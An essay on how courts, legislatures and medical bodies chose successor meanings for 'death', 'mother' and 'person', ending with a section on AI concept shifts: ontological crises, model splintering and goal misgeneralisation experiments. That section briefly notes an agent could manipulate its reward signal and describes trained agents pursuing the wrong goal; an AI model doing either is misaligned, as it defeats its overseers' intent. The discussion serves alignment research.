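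Early decisions also face the problem Waismann described, that nobody can draw a line for a kind of case they have not imagined. Idaho's legislators almost certainly were not thinking of Nora. A legislature can repeal a statute, but if copies have no vote, only other people can change the rule that excludes them. Bostrom and Shulman therefore advise against making many specific, permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove the desire to reverse them.

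Even this caution may assume too much. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* complains that the two philosophers adapt the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world where its basic concepts will no longer apply. According to a reply in the comments on that essay, the propositions are "the wreckage of an abandoned book project". The essay's complaint is fair for "one person, one vote", which needs a way of counting persons, but weaker for protection from pain, which matters however many persons there are.

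Some matters have to be settled before the first scan, such as who pays to keep the copy running, who may switch it off and who is liable for any harm it does. Judges had to decide what happened to the Davises' frozen embryos partly because the clinic had never given the couple its forms. A scanning clinic could require an agreement about the house and the debt, but the copy should have a chance to contest it after starting up. British law gives a surrogate time to reconsider after the birth. A copy has a stronger claim to such time because, if it is a new person, nobody could have asked for its consent beforehand.

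## Do ordinary people accept the concepts that institutions chose?

If Nora were copied and her friends treated the copy as Nora, no statute could stop them. People grieve, blame and make promises according to their own understanding of death, parenthood and personhood, whatever the legal definitions. Researchers have studied this most closely for death, where they can compare people's answers with an established legal definition.

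### Whom do people call dead?

*Death and organ procurement* (Siminoff, Burant and Youngner, 2004) reports a telephone survey of 1,351 randomly selected adults in Ohio. Interviewers described three patients and asked whether each was dead and whether the respondent would donate that patient's organs.

| Patient | In law | Respondents who called the patient dead |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-dead | dead | 86.2% |
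| In a coma | alive | 57.2% |
| In a persistent vegetative state | alive | 34.1% |

Most respondents agreed with the law that the brain-dead patient was dead, but not because they were following it. Only 33.7% believed that a brain-dead person is legally dead. Many went further than the law and called the comatose patient dead. The survey can't show why. They may have thought that a person is gone once consciousness is gone, or confused a coma with brain death.

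According to *Many people still misunderstand "brain death" and its relation to organ donation*, 28% of respondents mistakenly thought that brain-dead patients can still hear, and nearly 60% that doctors stop the respirator before surgeons take the organs. Someone who thinks the respirator is stopped first has not knowingly accepted surgery on a donor whose heart is still beating.

Some people who say brain death is not death may distrust the doctors' diagnosis rather than reject the definition. *A scoping review of the perceptions of death* describes interviews with hospital patients in Brazil, 77% of whom did not think of brain death as death. But 26.5% did not trust the diagnosis and another 55.1% trusted it only partly.

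High support for organ donation doesn't show that people accept brain death as death. In HRSA's *2025 National Survey of Organ Donation Attitudes and Practices*, 93% of 10,008 American adults supported donation, and the figure has stayed between 90% and 95% since 1993. The survey asked whether people agreed with 19 statements about donation, but none addressed whether a brain-dead donor is dead.

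### When people know the facts

In *An Investigation into the Public’s Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death*, Ludka, Hurse and Brummett (2025) tried to clear up confusion about brain death before asking for opinions. They showed 1,386 American adults a two-minute explanatory video and then gave them a five-question quiz, on which the average score was nearly 90%. Participants next read about C.H., a brain-dead patient whose family insisted that C.H. would remain alive until the heart stopped.

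Of all participants, 81.1% correctly answered that C.H. was dead under American law, but 41.9% thought the hospital should have to continue treatment if the family rejected brain death. That share was 34.1% among those who knew C.H. was legally dead, which implies about 75% among those who got the law wrong. Misunderstanding the law therefore made a large difference, but about two-thirds of the people who would require treatment knew that C.H. was legally dead.

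The question about C.H. concerned the law, so the answers don't show how many participants personally thought C.H. was alive. Some probably wanted to respect the family's view without sharing it, since only 24.4% would want further treatment for themselves. Most participants also thought the family should pay.

Students training for hospital work gave similar answers in *Polish Nursing and Midwifery Master's Students' Perceptions of Ethical and Legal Dilemmas*. Of 269 students, 82.5% accepted the medical definition of brain death, yet 45.4% opposed disconnecting life support against the family's wishes and 34.9% supported it. A student could accept the definition and oppose disconnection without contradiction by thinking that the patient is dead but that doctors still owe the family something.

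Even specialists do not all accept that the law's two criteria detect one event. *A survey of American neurologists about brain death* reports that 54% of 192 neurologists said "no" when asked whether brain death and cardiac death are the same state. The question was badly worded because it added "i.e., are both death of the patient?", and a neurologist might think that both are death but are different states. Neurologists dissented much less when asked about a particular patient. Ludka and colleagues cite a survey about a brain-dead patient whom doctors had supported for eight months because the family objected. Only 16% of American neurologists denied that the patient had been dead during that time.

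### Must a donor be dead?

The Ohio survey is also relevant to the dead donor rule because 33.5% of respondents would have donated the organs of at least one patient they classed as alive. Schmidt (2004) replied to the survey in *The Ohio Study in Light of National Data and Clinical Experience*, reporting that many families would donate once they concluded that a relative could not survive the brain injury, even if the relative did not meet every criterion for brain death.

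Nair-Collins, Green and Sutin (2015), in *Abandoning the dead donor rule?*, tested public support for the rule more directly. They asked 1,096 Americans to consider a patient in an irreversible coma who could not breathe unaided, and told them that removing the patient's organs would cause death. 71% agreed that donation should be legal in this situation, and 67% would want to donate in it themselves. Of those willing to donate after death, 76% would also donate in this situation.

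For these respondents, permission seems to have depended more on consent and the permanent loss of consciousness than on the word "dead". That could also explain why the Ohio respondents were more cautious. They were deciding for someone else, and some who called a patient alive may have hoped for a recovery. But an internet survey can't show that people would feel the same in a hospital. Some participants may also have assumed the patient was already dead, whatever the researchers told them.

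Approval of the surgery may even lead people to call a donor dead, rather than the other way round. In *Moral Evaluations of Organ Transplantation Influence Judgments of Death and Causation* (Nair-Collins and Gerend, 2015), 219 people recruited online read about John, who would never wake up and could not breathe without a machine. The story did not use the words "dead" or "brain death". In one version John had signed a donor card and his family agreed to donation. In the other he had refused on religious grounds, and a bigoted surgeon took his organs at night out of spite.

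John's body was in the same condition in both versions. When the donation was consensual, 69% said he was dead before the surgery, but only 34% did when the surgeon removed his organs out of spite. The share who said the surgeon caused his death was 20% in the consensual version and 62% in the spiteful one. A second experiment, with 267 other people and a homeless patient, found a smaller difference, 54% to 35%.

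Nair-Collins and Gerend offer two explanations. People who want to condemn the surgeon may use motivated reasoning to conclude that he killed someone. Or the ordinary concept of death may be partly moral, so that what others may do to a body affects whether it counts as dead. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. They also had no neutral version, so we don't know whether approval made more people call John dead or disgust made fewer do so.

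### Restarted blood flow

Surveys about normothermic regional perfusion (NRP) mostly measure willingness to donate. Healio's *Use of normothermic regional perfusion may not impact public perception* (2024) reports on a survey that asked 1,062 American adults about three kinds of donation: after brain death, with the heart restarted outside the body, and with the heart restarted inside the body by thoraco-abdominal NRP. Many were willing to donate whichever procedure surgeons used, and 79% wanted one that made the most use of their organs. Respondents could give these answers without deciding whether the donor was dead.

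Tan, Cruse and colleagues (2026), in *Willing to Donate?*, asked 505 British adults to imagine a relative's death. In one story, the relative's heart had stopped for good and a machine would keep blood flowing to the kidneys and liver, but not to the heart or brain. Seventy-three per cent were willing to donate, the same share as after brain death. The stories stated that the relative had died, so participants did not have to judge this. Some still found it hard to accept. One acknowledged that the person was not alive, but wrote that the flowing blood "makes it feel like the person is still alive in part".

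A survey published in 2026 did collect people's reasons. After reading a neutral description of thoraco-abdominal NRP, 51.5% of 975 American adults said that surgeons should use it, 14.4% said they should not, and 34.2% were uncertain. Participants then read five arguments from each side and chose the most convincing. This time 60.6% agreed with the supporters and 39.4% with the critics. The critics' share grew mainly because two-thirds of the uncertain participants joined them.

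People who sided with the critics doubted that donors were irreversibly dead, while those who sided with the supporters cited the benefit to more patients, which has no bearing on whether the donor is dead. So the majority support for NRP does not show that most people believe only blood flow to the brain matters in determining death.

### Real mothers and frozen embryos

For motherhood, some evidence comes from how people talk. The linguist George Lakoff observed in *Women, Fire, and Dangerous Things* (1987) that English speakers use "real mother" for different women. An adopted man may say he has never met his real mother, meaning the woman who gave birth to him. A woman who feels unsuited to raising children may say she could never be a real mother to anyone. Lakoff also imagined someone with genes from the eggs of twenty women, who would say her real mother was the woman who bore and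 raised her.

These are one linguist's examples of what people might naturally say, so we can't infer from them how many people would have sided with Crispina Calvert or Anna Johnson. They do show that "real" refers to different successor concepts in different conversations. When a court names one woman the natural mother, it settles her legal position, but people may keep using "real" in the other ways.

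Polls taken after Alabama's Supreme Court counted frozen embryos as children suggest that most Americans disagreed with the ruling. In an Axios/Ipsos poll in February 2024, about two-thirds opposed treating frozen embryos as people. That April, the Pew Research Center asked 8,709 adults about access to IVF, and 70% called it a good thing and 8% a bad thing. Even among those who strongly agreed that an embryo is a person with rights, about six in ten approved of access.

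Someone could hold both views consistently by supporting IVF in which doctors create few embryos and transfer them all, so that none are discarded. In a May 2024 Gallup poll that asked about IVF and destroying frozen embryos separately, 82% of Americans considered IVF morally acceptable, but only 49% thought the same of destroying the embryos, and 43% thought it wrong. Because different people answered the Pew and Gallup polls, we can't tell how many of those who call an embryo a person would let a clinic discard one.

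### One person in two places

Institutions have barely begun to decide who a copied person is, so experiments about copied minds can only show what people believe before any law defines it. Shaun Nichols and Michael Bruno (2010) tested Bernard Williams's claim that people's judgments about whether someone survives depend on how the case is described. When asked in general terms what a person needs in order to survive, people tended to mention memories and other psychological characteristics. But most who imagined losing their memories before a painful procedure still expected to feel the pain themselves. Participants largely continued to emphasize psychology even after considering a case that suggested the opposite.

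Sara Weaver and John Turri (2018) ran a series of studies in which participants consistently judged that the same person was in two places at once, which philosophers commonly assume is impossible. Nora's friends might likewise accept both the original and the copy as Nora without feeling that they had to choose. But that wouldn't settle whether both are married to Tom or which of them owes the money.

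Michael Laakasuo and colleagues (2018) asked people whether they approve of uploading a mind, not whether the person survives it. Familiarity with science fiction strongly predicted approval. People who were more easily disgusted by sexual matters, or who cared more about purity, were more likely to condemn uploading. Those reactions could influence how people vote on a law about copies, but they are poor evidence about whether a copy is the same person as the original.

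### Confusion, or different concepts for different purposes?

People who give mixed answers may be confused about the facts, or they may have a settled view that different purposes call for different concepts. A man might think his brain-dead sister is dead enough to donate her heart, but not dead enough for a hospital to turn off her ventilator while their mother objects. Truog and Miller defend a similar view of the law in *Changing the Conversation About Brain Death*. They compare "legally dead" with "legally blind", a status the law can give to people who still have some sight. On their view, the public could accept brain death as a legal status without believing that it is biological death.

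Neiders and Dranseika (2020), in *Minds, brains, and hearts*, found that 1,416 people in Latvia disagreed widely about how doctors should determine death. Most chose the whole-brain, higher-brain or circulatory criterion. This supports letting individuals choose, but disagreement between people is not evidence that any one person uses several concepts. Participants also tended to prefer less restrictive criteria for themselves than for their closest relatives, which is better evidence of that. A simpler explanation is that people may accept a risk of error for themselves that they would not impose on someone they love.

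Three tests would help to separate the explanations:

| Test | If people are confused | If they use different concepts for different purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Teach the facts to a random half of the participants | Many of those who learn the facts change their answers | Their answers hardly change |
| Ask each person about treatment, donation, burial and remarriage for the same patient, and repeat the questions a month later | The answers vary without a stable pattern | The answers differ by purpose but stay the same a month later |
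| Point out an apparent conflict between two answers | People withdraw one of them | People keep both and explain the difference |

The C.H. survey comes closest to testing the effect of teaching, but everyone watched the video, so we can't tell how much it changed their views. Neither explanation easily accounts for the experiments about John. Participants had the same medical facts and answered the same question, yet the share who called him dead differed by 35 percentage points depending on the surgeon's motive and whether John had consented. Better teaching would not obviously remove that difference, and a difference of purpose doesn't explain it either, because the surgeon was taking organs for transplant in both versions.

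## How did institutions decide which meaning would carry the weight?

Survey respondents can call the same patient dead in one story and alive in another without consequence, but courts, legislatures and medical bodies had to settle who could take a heart, raise a child or sue a clinic.

| Concept | Successor concepts | Who chose | Stated ground | Who gained | Still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
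| Death | Loss of circulation; loss of all brain functions | A Harvard committee, then a presidential commission and state legislatures | Harvard: hopeless treatment and controversy over organs. Commission: two signs of one event | Organ recipients, hospitals, doctors who feared prosecution | Whether a body without a working brain is dead |
| End of circulation | No return to the body; no return to the brain | The American transplant network's board, through rules on surgery that leave the definition open | Donor safety and the organ shortage | Organ recipients | Whether the donors are legally dead |
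| Mother | Genetic, gestational and intended mother | California's Supreme Court | The child would not exist without the intended parents' plan | People who use surrogates | Whether birth should decide, as in Britain |
| Genetic mother | Woman who supplies the nucleus; woman who supplies the rest of the egg | British ministers and Parliament | Mitochondrial DNA does not shape looks or personality | Women with mitochondrial disease; donors who want anonymity | Whether the child may learn who the donor is |
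| Father | Genetic father; mother's husband | California's legislature, with the US Supreme Court's approval | Protecting the family | Husbands | Whether a child can have both |
| Unborn child | Child; property; something in between | The supreme courts of Tennessee and Alabama | Tennessee: potential for life. Alabama: no exception in the statute | Tennessee: the partner avoiding parenthood. Alabama: couples suing a clinic | Whether clinics may discard embryos |
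| Same person | Same living body; same continuing mind | Nobody, though three states deny personhood to AI | None that concerns copies | Perhaps companies that would own copies | Nearly everything |

### Discovery or decision

In *Defining Death*, the presidential commission denied that it was giving death a new meaning. It argued that doctors who felt for a pulse had always taken the loss of heartbeat and breathing as evidence of death, not as death itself, and that they needed other evidence when a ventilator masked that loss. The commission called its position "deliberately conservative". It also rejected the wording of earlier bills, which said that a brain-dead patient would be "considered dead", because readers might infer that the patient was alive by some better standard; the Act says instead that such a patient "is dead".

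Yet the commission also held that doctors could not settle the matter alone, because society had to judge whether their standards matched its "settled values". It is odd for values to matter if the brain criterion is only a new way to detect an old event. The two claims are consistent if the public only had to confirm what it had always meant by "dead". But before the ventilator, the public had never had to decide whether "dead" meant the loss of brain function or the loss of heartbeat and breathing.

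Philosophers still disagree about whether there was a correct definition of death to discover. Lizza (2018), in *In Defense of Brain Death*, argues that we can't say when something has died until we know what kind of thing it is, such as an organism or a person. He thinks biology alone doesn't tell us which kind matters for a practical purpose, because the choice also involves metaphysical, moral and cultural considerations. Nair-Collins (2018), in *A Biological Theory of Death*, accepts that science is not free of values but denies that this makes all definitions equally good. He thinks one biological account of death is better than its rivals, and that brain-dead patients are alive by that account. Both could be right, because Nair-Collins may have the best theory of when an organism dies and it would still be an open question whether a surgeon's permission to take a heart should depend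 on the organism's death.

The case that institutions discovered a meaning is much weaker for motherhood, where biology left two candidates. California's judges were revising the concept, though they wrote of finding the "natural mother". *Technology as Driver for Morally Motivated Conceptual Engineering* (Veluwenkamp, Capasso and colleagues, 2022) observes that people often fail to recognise when a new technology calls for this kind of revision.

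Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, use "adaptation" to mean revising a concept mainly to preserve its function. That describes the commission's aim well, but the concept of death had several functions. The word "dead" used to mark when doctors should stop treatment, when families should mourn and when heirs could claim. If no single successor serves all these functions equally well, whoever adapts the concept has to decide which function matters most.

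*Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance* (Halsband, 2025) argues that people often overstate what conceptual engineering can achieve. A new term such as "brain death" can settle what to call patients on ventilators but not how doctors should treat them. Halsband argues that an engineered concept can guide people only if it connects with the moral considerations behind the old one. She proposes making that connection through *reflective equilibrium*, which means adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they agree.

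Suppose we believe that surgeons may take hearts only from the dead, that a willing donor who will never wake or breathe again may give hers, and that her body is still alive. These beliefs conflict, so we must give one up. We could forbid the donation, let surgeons take hearts from some living donors, or count her as dead. Counting her as dead resolves the conflict only if we can explain why she no longer needs the protection that the rule gives to the living.

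By this standard, some institutions did better than others. California's court connected motherhood with who was likely to have the child's interests at heart. The Harvard committee hardly explained why its patients had lost the claims of the living. Tennessee put embryos in a new category that offered almost no guidance, while Alabama's legislature gave clinics guidance but did not revise the concept.

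An Orthodox Jewish family and a transplant surgeon may each reach reflective equilibrium, bringing their own beliefs into harmony, and still disagree about the same patient. In *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Moral Progress, and Rule Following*, Lane (2025) draws on Wittgenstein to question common assumptions about how far anyone can justify an ethical response to such disruptions. Even if no response is uniquely correct, we can criticise one whose stated reasons don't support it. British ministers, for example, justified concealing a mitochondrial donor's name by claiming that her mitochondria don't affect personality.

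### One meaning for every purpose?

In *Statutory Definition of the Standards for Determining Human Death* (1972), Capron and Kass wanted the law to have a single concept of death. They wrote that separate definitions for separate purposes "would create chaos" and would imply that some people were "more dead" than others. They also thought it rather foolish for the law to offer several arbitrary definitions of a natural phenomenon. As far as they knew, nobody had argued for a special definition of death for any purpose other than transplantation.

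The law professor Roger Dworkin did so the next year. Dworkin (1973), in *Death in Context*, thought lawyers should begin by asking, "What difference does it make whether somebody is dead?" The answers have little in common:

- **Homicide.** A man who shoots to kill is equally dangerous and blameworthy if his victim happens to survive. The law requires a death for a murder conviction mainly because juries might otherwise refuse to convict.
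- **Transplants.** The law has to balance people who need a heart against desperately ill people who have a healthy one.
- **Inheritance.** A patient's chance of recovery may be too small to justify keeping his property from his wife and children, yet large enough that nobody should end it by removing his heart.

Dworkin thought it would be a coincidence if one moment suited all three. He proposed that the law stop using the word "death" and state directly when each consequence follows. For example, the law might forbid removing a heart until it has stopped beating. Dworkin would change homicide law if it then treated a transplant surgeon like a gunman.

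Dworkin claimed that the law already worked this way, citing its treatment of missing people. For distributing a missing man's property, most states presumed him dead after a fixed period, usually seven years. But 21 of them used a shorter period, usually five years, when deciding whether his wife had committed bigamy by remarrying. New York waited 25 years before presuming the death of unknown heirs who had not claimed their share of a sale. Virginia presumed people dead after only six months if they had been in the path of the floods that followed Hurricane Camille.

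These rules are weaker evidence than Dworkin supposed, because they set how long to wait when nobody knows what has happened to someone. A state can demand stronger evidence before giving away a man's house than before excusing his wife, and still mean the same thing by "dead" in both cases. Dworkin replied that the law's view of people can show only in how it treats them or their property, so treating a man as dead is the same as holding that he is dead. But he also reported that several states let a man who came back recover some or all of his property, and that Tennessee sometimes let him insist on resuming his marriage. Those rules are hard to explain unless the states accepted that he had been alive all along.

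The presidential commission answered Dworkin with a case from Connecticut. In February 1981 doctors found that Melanie Bacchiochi had irreversibly lost all brain function. The state's statute on brain death covered only organ donors, and she was not one, so her doctor was afraid to turn off the respirator. A doctor writing in the state's medical journal complained that she was "dead for transplantation, but not dead otherwise". A judge declined to change the legal definition but assured the doctors informally that they would not be liable. The commission conceded that several definitions of death were logically possible, but thought that calling one person both dead and alive would cause "nothing but confusion". It said that lawmakers who found a special need could create a separate status for it under another name.

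A single definition of death at least gives doctors an answer in cases that legislators didn't foresee. Dworkin could fairly reply that Connecticut's mistake was to write a rule for surgeons and none for turning off respirators. But legislators who must write a separate rule for every consequence of death will always miss some, and each omission leaves a doctor in the same position as Bacchiochi's doctor.

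Other writers have since come closer to Dworkin's view. McMahan, in *An Alternative to Brain Death*, calls the belief that death is a single concept a common mistake in this debate. Bioethics Today's *'Death' is Like 'Health'* compares death with health, which no single theory fully explains because it matters to us biologically, morally, politically and in how it feels. This does not show that the law should use several concepts of death. People may still need one clear legal definition, just as drivers need a definite speed limit even though it ignores most of what makes driving dangerous.

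Dworkin's approach works better for parenthood because different people can meet a child's different needs. In the earlier example, Dana donated an egg, Ruth carried the pregnancy, and Alice and her husband Ben planned to raise the child. A doctor who wants the family's medical history should ask Dana and Ben. Ruth should decide about treatment while she is pregnant. Alice and Ben can have custody and pay for the child's upbringing. None of this requires deciding who the "real" mother is. German law already lets a child find out who her genetic father is without changing who must support her. The California surrogate who won recognition as a mother later lost joint custody.

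The law can separate information from parenthood fairly safely, but it should be slower to divide up the daily work of raising a child. If one person pays for a child and another makes every decision, each has a reason to resent the other, so support and custody usually belong together. And when a newborn needs emergency surgery, someone must have clear authority to consent to it.

Death leaves less room for division because all the consequences fall on one body, and some, such as the removal of a heart, can't be undone the way a court can undo an inheritance. That is a reason to accept Dworkin's suggestion in one direction only. A state could let heirs inherit before surgeons may operate, but it would be reckless to let surgeons take the heart of a patient whom the law considered too likely to recover for his heirs to inherit.

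### Useful falsehoods

A *legal fiction* is a statement the law treats as true although the people applying it know it is false. Shah, Truog and Miller argue in *Death and legal fictions* (2011) that current practice depends on two fictions that nobody admits. Doctors declare patients dead when the brain has failed, although the body still works as a living organism. They also declare patients dead shortly after circulation stops, when it might still be possible to restart it.

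Shah, Truog and Miller think that current transplant practice is mostly ethical. But they worry that the public does not know that surgeons take vital organs from donors who are still alive, and they doubt that this can stay hidden for long. Complete honesty would require large changes to the law. As a second-best policy, they propose that officials keep the present rules but acknowledge the legal fictions in them, which might eventually lead to a law that doesn't need those fictions.

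Truog and Miller compare brain death to legal blindness. The term "legally blind" deceives nobody, but donors who sign a card may not realise that "legally dead" could differ from "dead". *Rethinking Brain Death as a Legal Fiction* (2018) notes that critics have called the legal-fiction approach "deceptive and undemocratic", and replies that the approach is justified only if the fiction is openly acknowledged.

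Openness could also damage trust. The rule that donors must be dead reassures people because they take it literally. If officials announced that the law merely treats donors as dead, the rule would reassure people much less, and some might stop registering. The New Atlantis' *What and When Is Death?* reports that surgeons in the United States took over 28,000 organs from about 8,000 dead donors in 2007, and that doctors had declared roughly 90% of those donors dead by the brain criterion. It calls belief in a corpse with a beating heart "exceedingly useful". Without that belief, surgeons would either lose most of those organs or have to accept killing donors by removing them.

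Secrecy is still the greater risk, since families can see the heart monitor and the arguments are already in print. But officials can't simply admit that the law relies on a fiction, because many experts deny that it does. The New Atlantis itself argues that a body with no consciousness and no drive to breathe really is dead. It would be fairer to tell donors that their heart will be beating when surgery begins, that the law will count them as dead, and that experts disagree about whether the body is still alive. That would tell them what they need to know before they sign, whoever is right about the biology.

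The same test applies to the British legal fiction that nobody used a mitochondrial donor's egg. The fiction does no harm when it stops the donor from claiming parenthood, which she never expected, but it is harder to defend when it stops the child, once grown, from learning her name.

### Choosers with something to gain

After the Harvard report, Capron, Kass, Hans Jonas and the theologian Paul Ramsey all argued for judging the new definition without regard to its effect on transplants. The 1981 commission and the 2008 President's Council both adopted that principle, but keeping the subjects apart proved difficult. *The Definition of Death and the Ethics of Organ Procurement*, a staff paper for the Council (Rubenstein, Cohen and Jackson, 2006), advised keeping the question of death "as separate as possible" from the wish for organs, yet warned in the same passage that too much caution has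 "a high cost in organs lost". The New Atlantis goes further and concedes that, if nobody needed the organs, doctors would surely take Jonas's advice to turn off the ventilator and let the patient die.

Who takes part, and what interest they have in the outcome, matters more for a choice than for a factual finding, because other people can check a finding but evidence alone cannot correct a choice. Transplant surgeons influenced the Harvard report, and the transplant network's board adopted its first rules on restarted blood flow before the public could comment. The Calverts and Anna Johnson, by contrast, each had lawyers arguing for them in court. The people with the most at stake are often the least able to speak for themselves, including unconscious patients, newborns and any future copies of a mind.

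Excluding everyone with an interest would also exclude most of those who understand the subject. Transplant surgeons know best whether blood can reach a donor's brain, and they should give evidence about it without having the final vote. The 1981 commission preferred legislatures to courts for a similar reason. A court hears mainly from the parties to one dispute, whereas a legislature can invite doctors, patients and religious groups. The commission did not expect the definition of death to attract powerful interest groups, as economic questions do, and it believed the public and the professions broadly agreed. By 2023, that agreement had broken down so far that a dispute halted the revision of the Act.

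### Letting people choose for themselves

If experts disagree and every institution has interests, one option is to let each person choose a definition of death. Lizza thinks his view supports a more pluralistic law, and New Jersey already exempts patients who reject the brain criterion on religious grounds. The presidential commission opposed such exemptions in 1981, predicting "unfortunate and mischievous results". It argued that whether someone is dead affects the rights of other people and of the state, so the question is not one "for personal (or familial) self-determination".

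If people can choose their own definition of death, the same act can have different legal results. Suppose a gunman shoots two strangers, one who has accepted the brain criterion and one who has rejected it, and both lose all brain function. Until the second man's heart stops, the gunman has committed one murder and one attempted murder, the second man's wife can't remarry, and his life insurer doesn't have to pay. An exemption could avoid this by covering only treatment and organ donation, with the ordinary definition still governing murder, marriage and insurance. But the law would then have to give up the single meaning of death that Capron and Kass wanted. Individual choice is much easier to combine with Dworkin's approach.

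The choice would cause fewer practical problems than the commission's warning suggests, because it would seldom make a difference. In the commission's own survey of four acute-care hospitals, only about 8% of the patients who died could have met the brain criterion before their hearts stopped. Few organs would be lost either, since someone who rejects brain death is unlikely to want to donate while their heart is beating. The main burden would be intensive care, which can last for days or, as in Jahi McMath's case, for years, while other patients may need the bed and the nurses. Charging the family, as most participants in the C.H. survey preferred, would protect insurers but limit the exemption to people who could afford it.

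The commission compromised by keeping one definition and being flexible about what happens after a doctor declares death. Some of the hospitals it surveyed left the ventilator on for several hours while families came to terms with the death or decided about donation. A fixed period, long enough to find another hospital, would meet many families' needs and place a predictable burden on others. It would not satisfy a family who believe that turning off the machine will kill their daughter. In such cases, a patient's own written refusal, made in advance, is a better basis for an exemption than an objection that relatives raise after the injury, because it shows that the belief is the patient's own.

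Someone might instead want to count as dead earlier, once they have permanently lost consciousness. The law has less reason to grant this choice, because most people who want it can refuse life support in advance, and nobody then has to treat a breathing patient as a corpse. A mistaken diagnosis would also be far worse.

Leaving the decision to individuals is also less neutral than it looks. Letting each couple decide what happens to their frozen embryos is unacceptable to someone who believes that embryos are children, since parents may not decide whether their child has a right to live. Similarly, adults may agree among themselves who will raise a child, but California's court would not let a mother sign away her duty of support, because the child had not agreed to it. A couple who are wrong to treat an embryo as property also do more harm than New Jersey does if it is wrong to treat a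 brain-dead patient as alive. The embryo loses everything it had, while in New Jersey other people lose the use of a hospital bed.

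## Are these decisions a guide for AI systems whose concepts change?

The judges and doctors in these cases could at least see that the old word no longer settled the question. An AI system may act on one successor concept without anyone noticing that there was a choice. This can happen when a system learns a goal in terms of a concept whose features always occur together in its training. If the features later stop occurring together, or the system acquires a more detailed model of the world, the goal has to attach to one part of the old concept or be shared among its parts.

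Suppose a hospital trains a system on old records to recognise when a patient has died. When the system detects a death, it cancels the patient's drugs, frees the bed and notifies the organ agency. In every record, the heart and the brain stopped within minutes of each other, so the system could have learned to respond to either. Its results would look correct until it was used on a patient on a ventilator whose brain had stopped but whose heart was still beating.

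### A corridor with an extra square

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is an early formal treatment of the problem. An agent's *ontology* is its model of what the world contains, and its *utility function* assigns a value to each state in that model. If the agent adopts a new ontology, its utility function may refer to things that the new ontology lacks, which de Blanc calls an *ontological crisis*. His first example is an agent that has to keep a room at a certain temperature, with the goal defined by the motion of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it must translate its goal before it can pursue it.

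Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of a reward signal, which stays the same whatever the agent learns about the world. De Blanc rejects this because the signal is only a proxy for what we want, and the agent might manipulate it. Similarly, a hospital that defined death as a signed death certificate could lower its death count by signing fewer certificates.

His worked example is a corridor. In the agent's first model the corridor has four squares, and the goal is to stand at the right end. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that there are five squares. De Blanc looks for a translation from the new squares to the old ones, using probabilities where there is no exact match, and a second translation back. He tests them as follows:

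1. Start on a square in the five-square model and translate it into the four-square model.
2. Move left or right there, and translate the result back.
3. Compare this with making the same move directly in the five-square model, and compare what the agent would see in each model.
4. Repeat the test in the other direction, and adjust both translations to make the total mismatch as small as possible.

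De Blanc's program began with random translations and improved them in small steps. The best of ten runs matched the new end squares with the old end squares and divided the new middle square almost equally between the old second and third squares. To value a new square, the agent multiplies the value of each old square by the probability that the two match, then adds the results. The last column below applies de Blanc's translation to a goal that he did not consider.

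| New square | Matching old square | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over intact because the new corridor still has one right end, but the other goal does not. Suppose the programmers had chosen the second square because visitors come in through a door beside it. In the longer corridor, the door might be beside the second square or the third. The agent would go to the second because it has the higher value, but the translation depends only on the structure of the two models, so it would be the same wherever the door was and whatever the goal was for. A judge who measured how closely two women resemble a traditional mother would face the same difficulty.

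De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would be impractical for large models. He ends by asking how humans reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes. The history of death and parenthood is a partial answer, although it shows what institutions did rather than what happens in one person's mind.

### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

A concept can also fail because the world has changed. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses death as its main example. It describes a hypothetical police AI that has learned the old definition, under which people are dead when their hearts stop, and so would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients. The paper calls this *model splintering*, which happens when the correlated features behind a concept stop occurring together and the label no longer fits so well. It is close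 to what philosophers call conceptual disruption. *Value splintering* is the same failure in a concept that a system's goal depends on.

Their remedy, *concept extrapolation*, is to extend the concept to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. That is a reasonable aim, but people disagreed about which part of the meaning of death to preserve.

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Concept Extrapolation*, recognises this. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he says that some concepts have one real successor and others have several. "Temperature" has at least two, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of being hot or cold. He thinks human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the boundary between humans and other beings is fairly clear, and that some of the biggest fights are about embryos and foetuses, where the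 boundary is unclear. His hopeful example is the American declaration that "all men are created equal", from which he sees a relatively straight line to votes for women. That line is much easier to see now than it was in 1776, and opponents of women's suffrage would have drawn a different one.

*Value generalisation 2*, a 2026 essay, explains why values are harder to extend than other concepts. An AI system can test a model of the world against the world, and drop any concept that does not help it predict events. It might predict well without the concept of a human being, but nobody wants it to drop human beings from its values. The essay points out that there is no ground truth against which to test a value.

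### Which feature does a trained system follow?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The agent could still play the game, but it pursued the wrong goal, a failure called *goal misgeneralisation*.

Brown and Young (2026) studied such failures more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to move through small mazes towards an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each move that didn't reach it. Because the colour and shape never varied, the training did not determine whether the goal was red things or crosses. Twelve agents trained on one object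 only, and another 96 trained on one object and then a second.

Brown and Young placed all 108 agents in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. They used 24 objects, which make 276 pairs, and ran each pair 100 times. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though their training had never involved such a choice. Brown and Young could give each object a score, like a chess rating, and use the scores to predict which object an agent would choose more often in pairs they had held back. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time.

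Shape usually mattered more than colour. After the second stage of training, agents also kept some of the values they had learned in the first, even for features that the second object lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. The agents therefore chose consistently between successor concepts, but no person had made the choice. It came from their type of network and the order of their training.

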